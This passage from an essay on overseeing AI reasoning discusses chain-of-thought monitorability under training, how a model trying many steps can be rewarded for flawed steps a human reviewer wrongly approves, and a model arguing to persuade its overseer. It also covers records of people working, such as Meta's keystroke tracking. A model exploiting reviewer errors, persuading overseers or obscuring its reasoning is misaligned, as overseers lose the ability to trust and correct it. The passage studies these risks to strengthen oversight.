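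The rule also doesn't shield the reasoning completely, since rewards for answers still shape it indirectly. Over the past year, OpenAI has become less confident that reasoning stays monitorable under such training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They call this control an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Developers who train on a model's own traces may therefore weaken the evidence its reasoning provides,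 even if no grader reads a step. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Approving a step and producing one

A person who writes a step has to work on the problem herself, but someone approving a model's step only has to find nothing wrong with it. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a frog, a model might propose halving the known number for a frog twice as long. Few people making the estimate themselves would do this, since halving an animal's length divides its volume by about eight. A reviewer may still approve it after reading a fluent justification.

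Training makes a reviewer's mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose she accepts only 5 per cent of flawed steps, and a model tries 20 different ones. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and the model is then rewarded for the step she wrongly accepted. In human demonstrations, that step would appear only as often as people take it. Farquhar and colleagues note that the danger grows if the model is allowed to argue for its action before the overseer decides. They did not test how far a model could persuade its overseer.

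Lightman and colleagues ran into a milder form of this difficulty. In the first phase of their work, which supplied about 5 per cent of the labels, labellers chose each next step from several candidates and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, each reasonable on its own, that made very slow progress. A person trying to finish the problem would have abandoned that approach. Other solutions needed constant correction by hand, and for the main phase the researchers stopped asking people to write steps.

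A reviewer also can't approve a subquestion that the model never proposed. If every candidate decomposition of the transit problem leaves out elderly passengers, a person who only accepts or rejects steps may not notice the omission. Only a record of people decomposing problems themselves shows what they would have done unprompted.

### Recording people at work again

At least one large developer began collecting such records in 2026, for a different reason. In April, News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, relaying a Reuters story, described software that Meta was installing on its US employees' work computers. The software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a set list of applications and websites. Meta wanted the data because its models still struggled to use features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.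 A spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train models, and Meta did not mention oversight as a purpose.

Meta employees objected to being recorded, and more than 1,500 signed a petition. By early June, Meta was letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* that Meta would suspend the programme over security concerns, with no date for its return. It is unclear whether the recordings ever trained a model, as Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found contradictory accounts.

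News Ghana also mentions reports from January that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. These finished products don't show the steps people took to make them.

Meta's recordings resemble Ought's data in one respect, because a screenshot followed by a click pairs a context with an action. The data would again come from outside the model, at least when an employee wasn't accepting an AI assistant's suggestion. But unlike Ought's data, the recordings don't show why an employee chose an option from a dropdown menu. They also include careless clicks.
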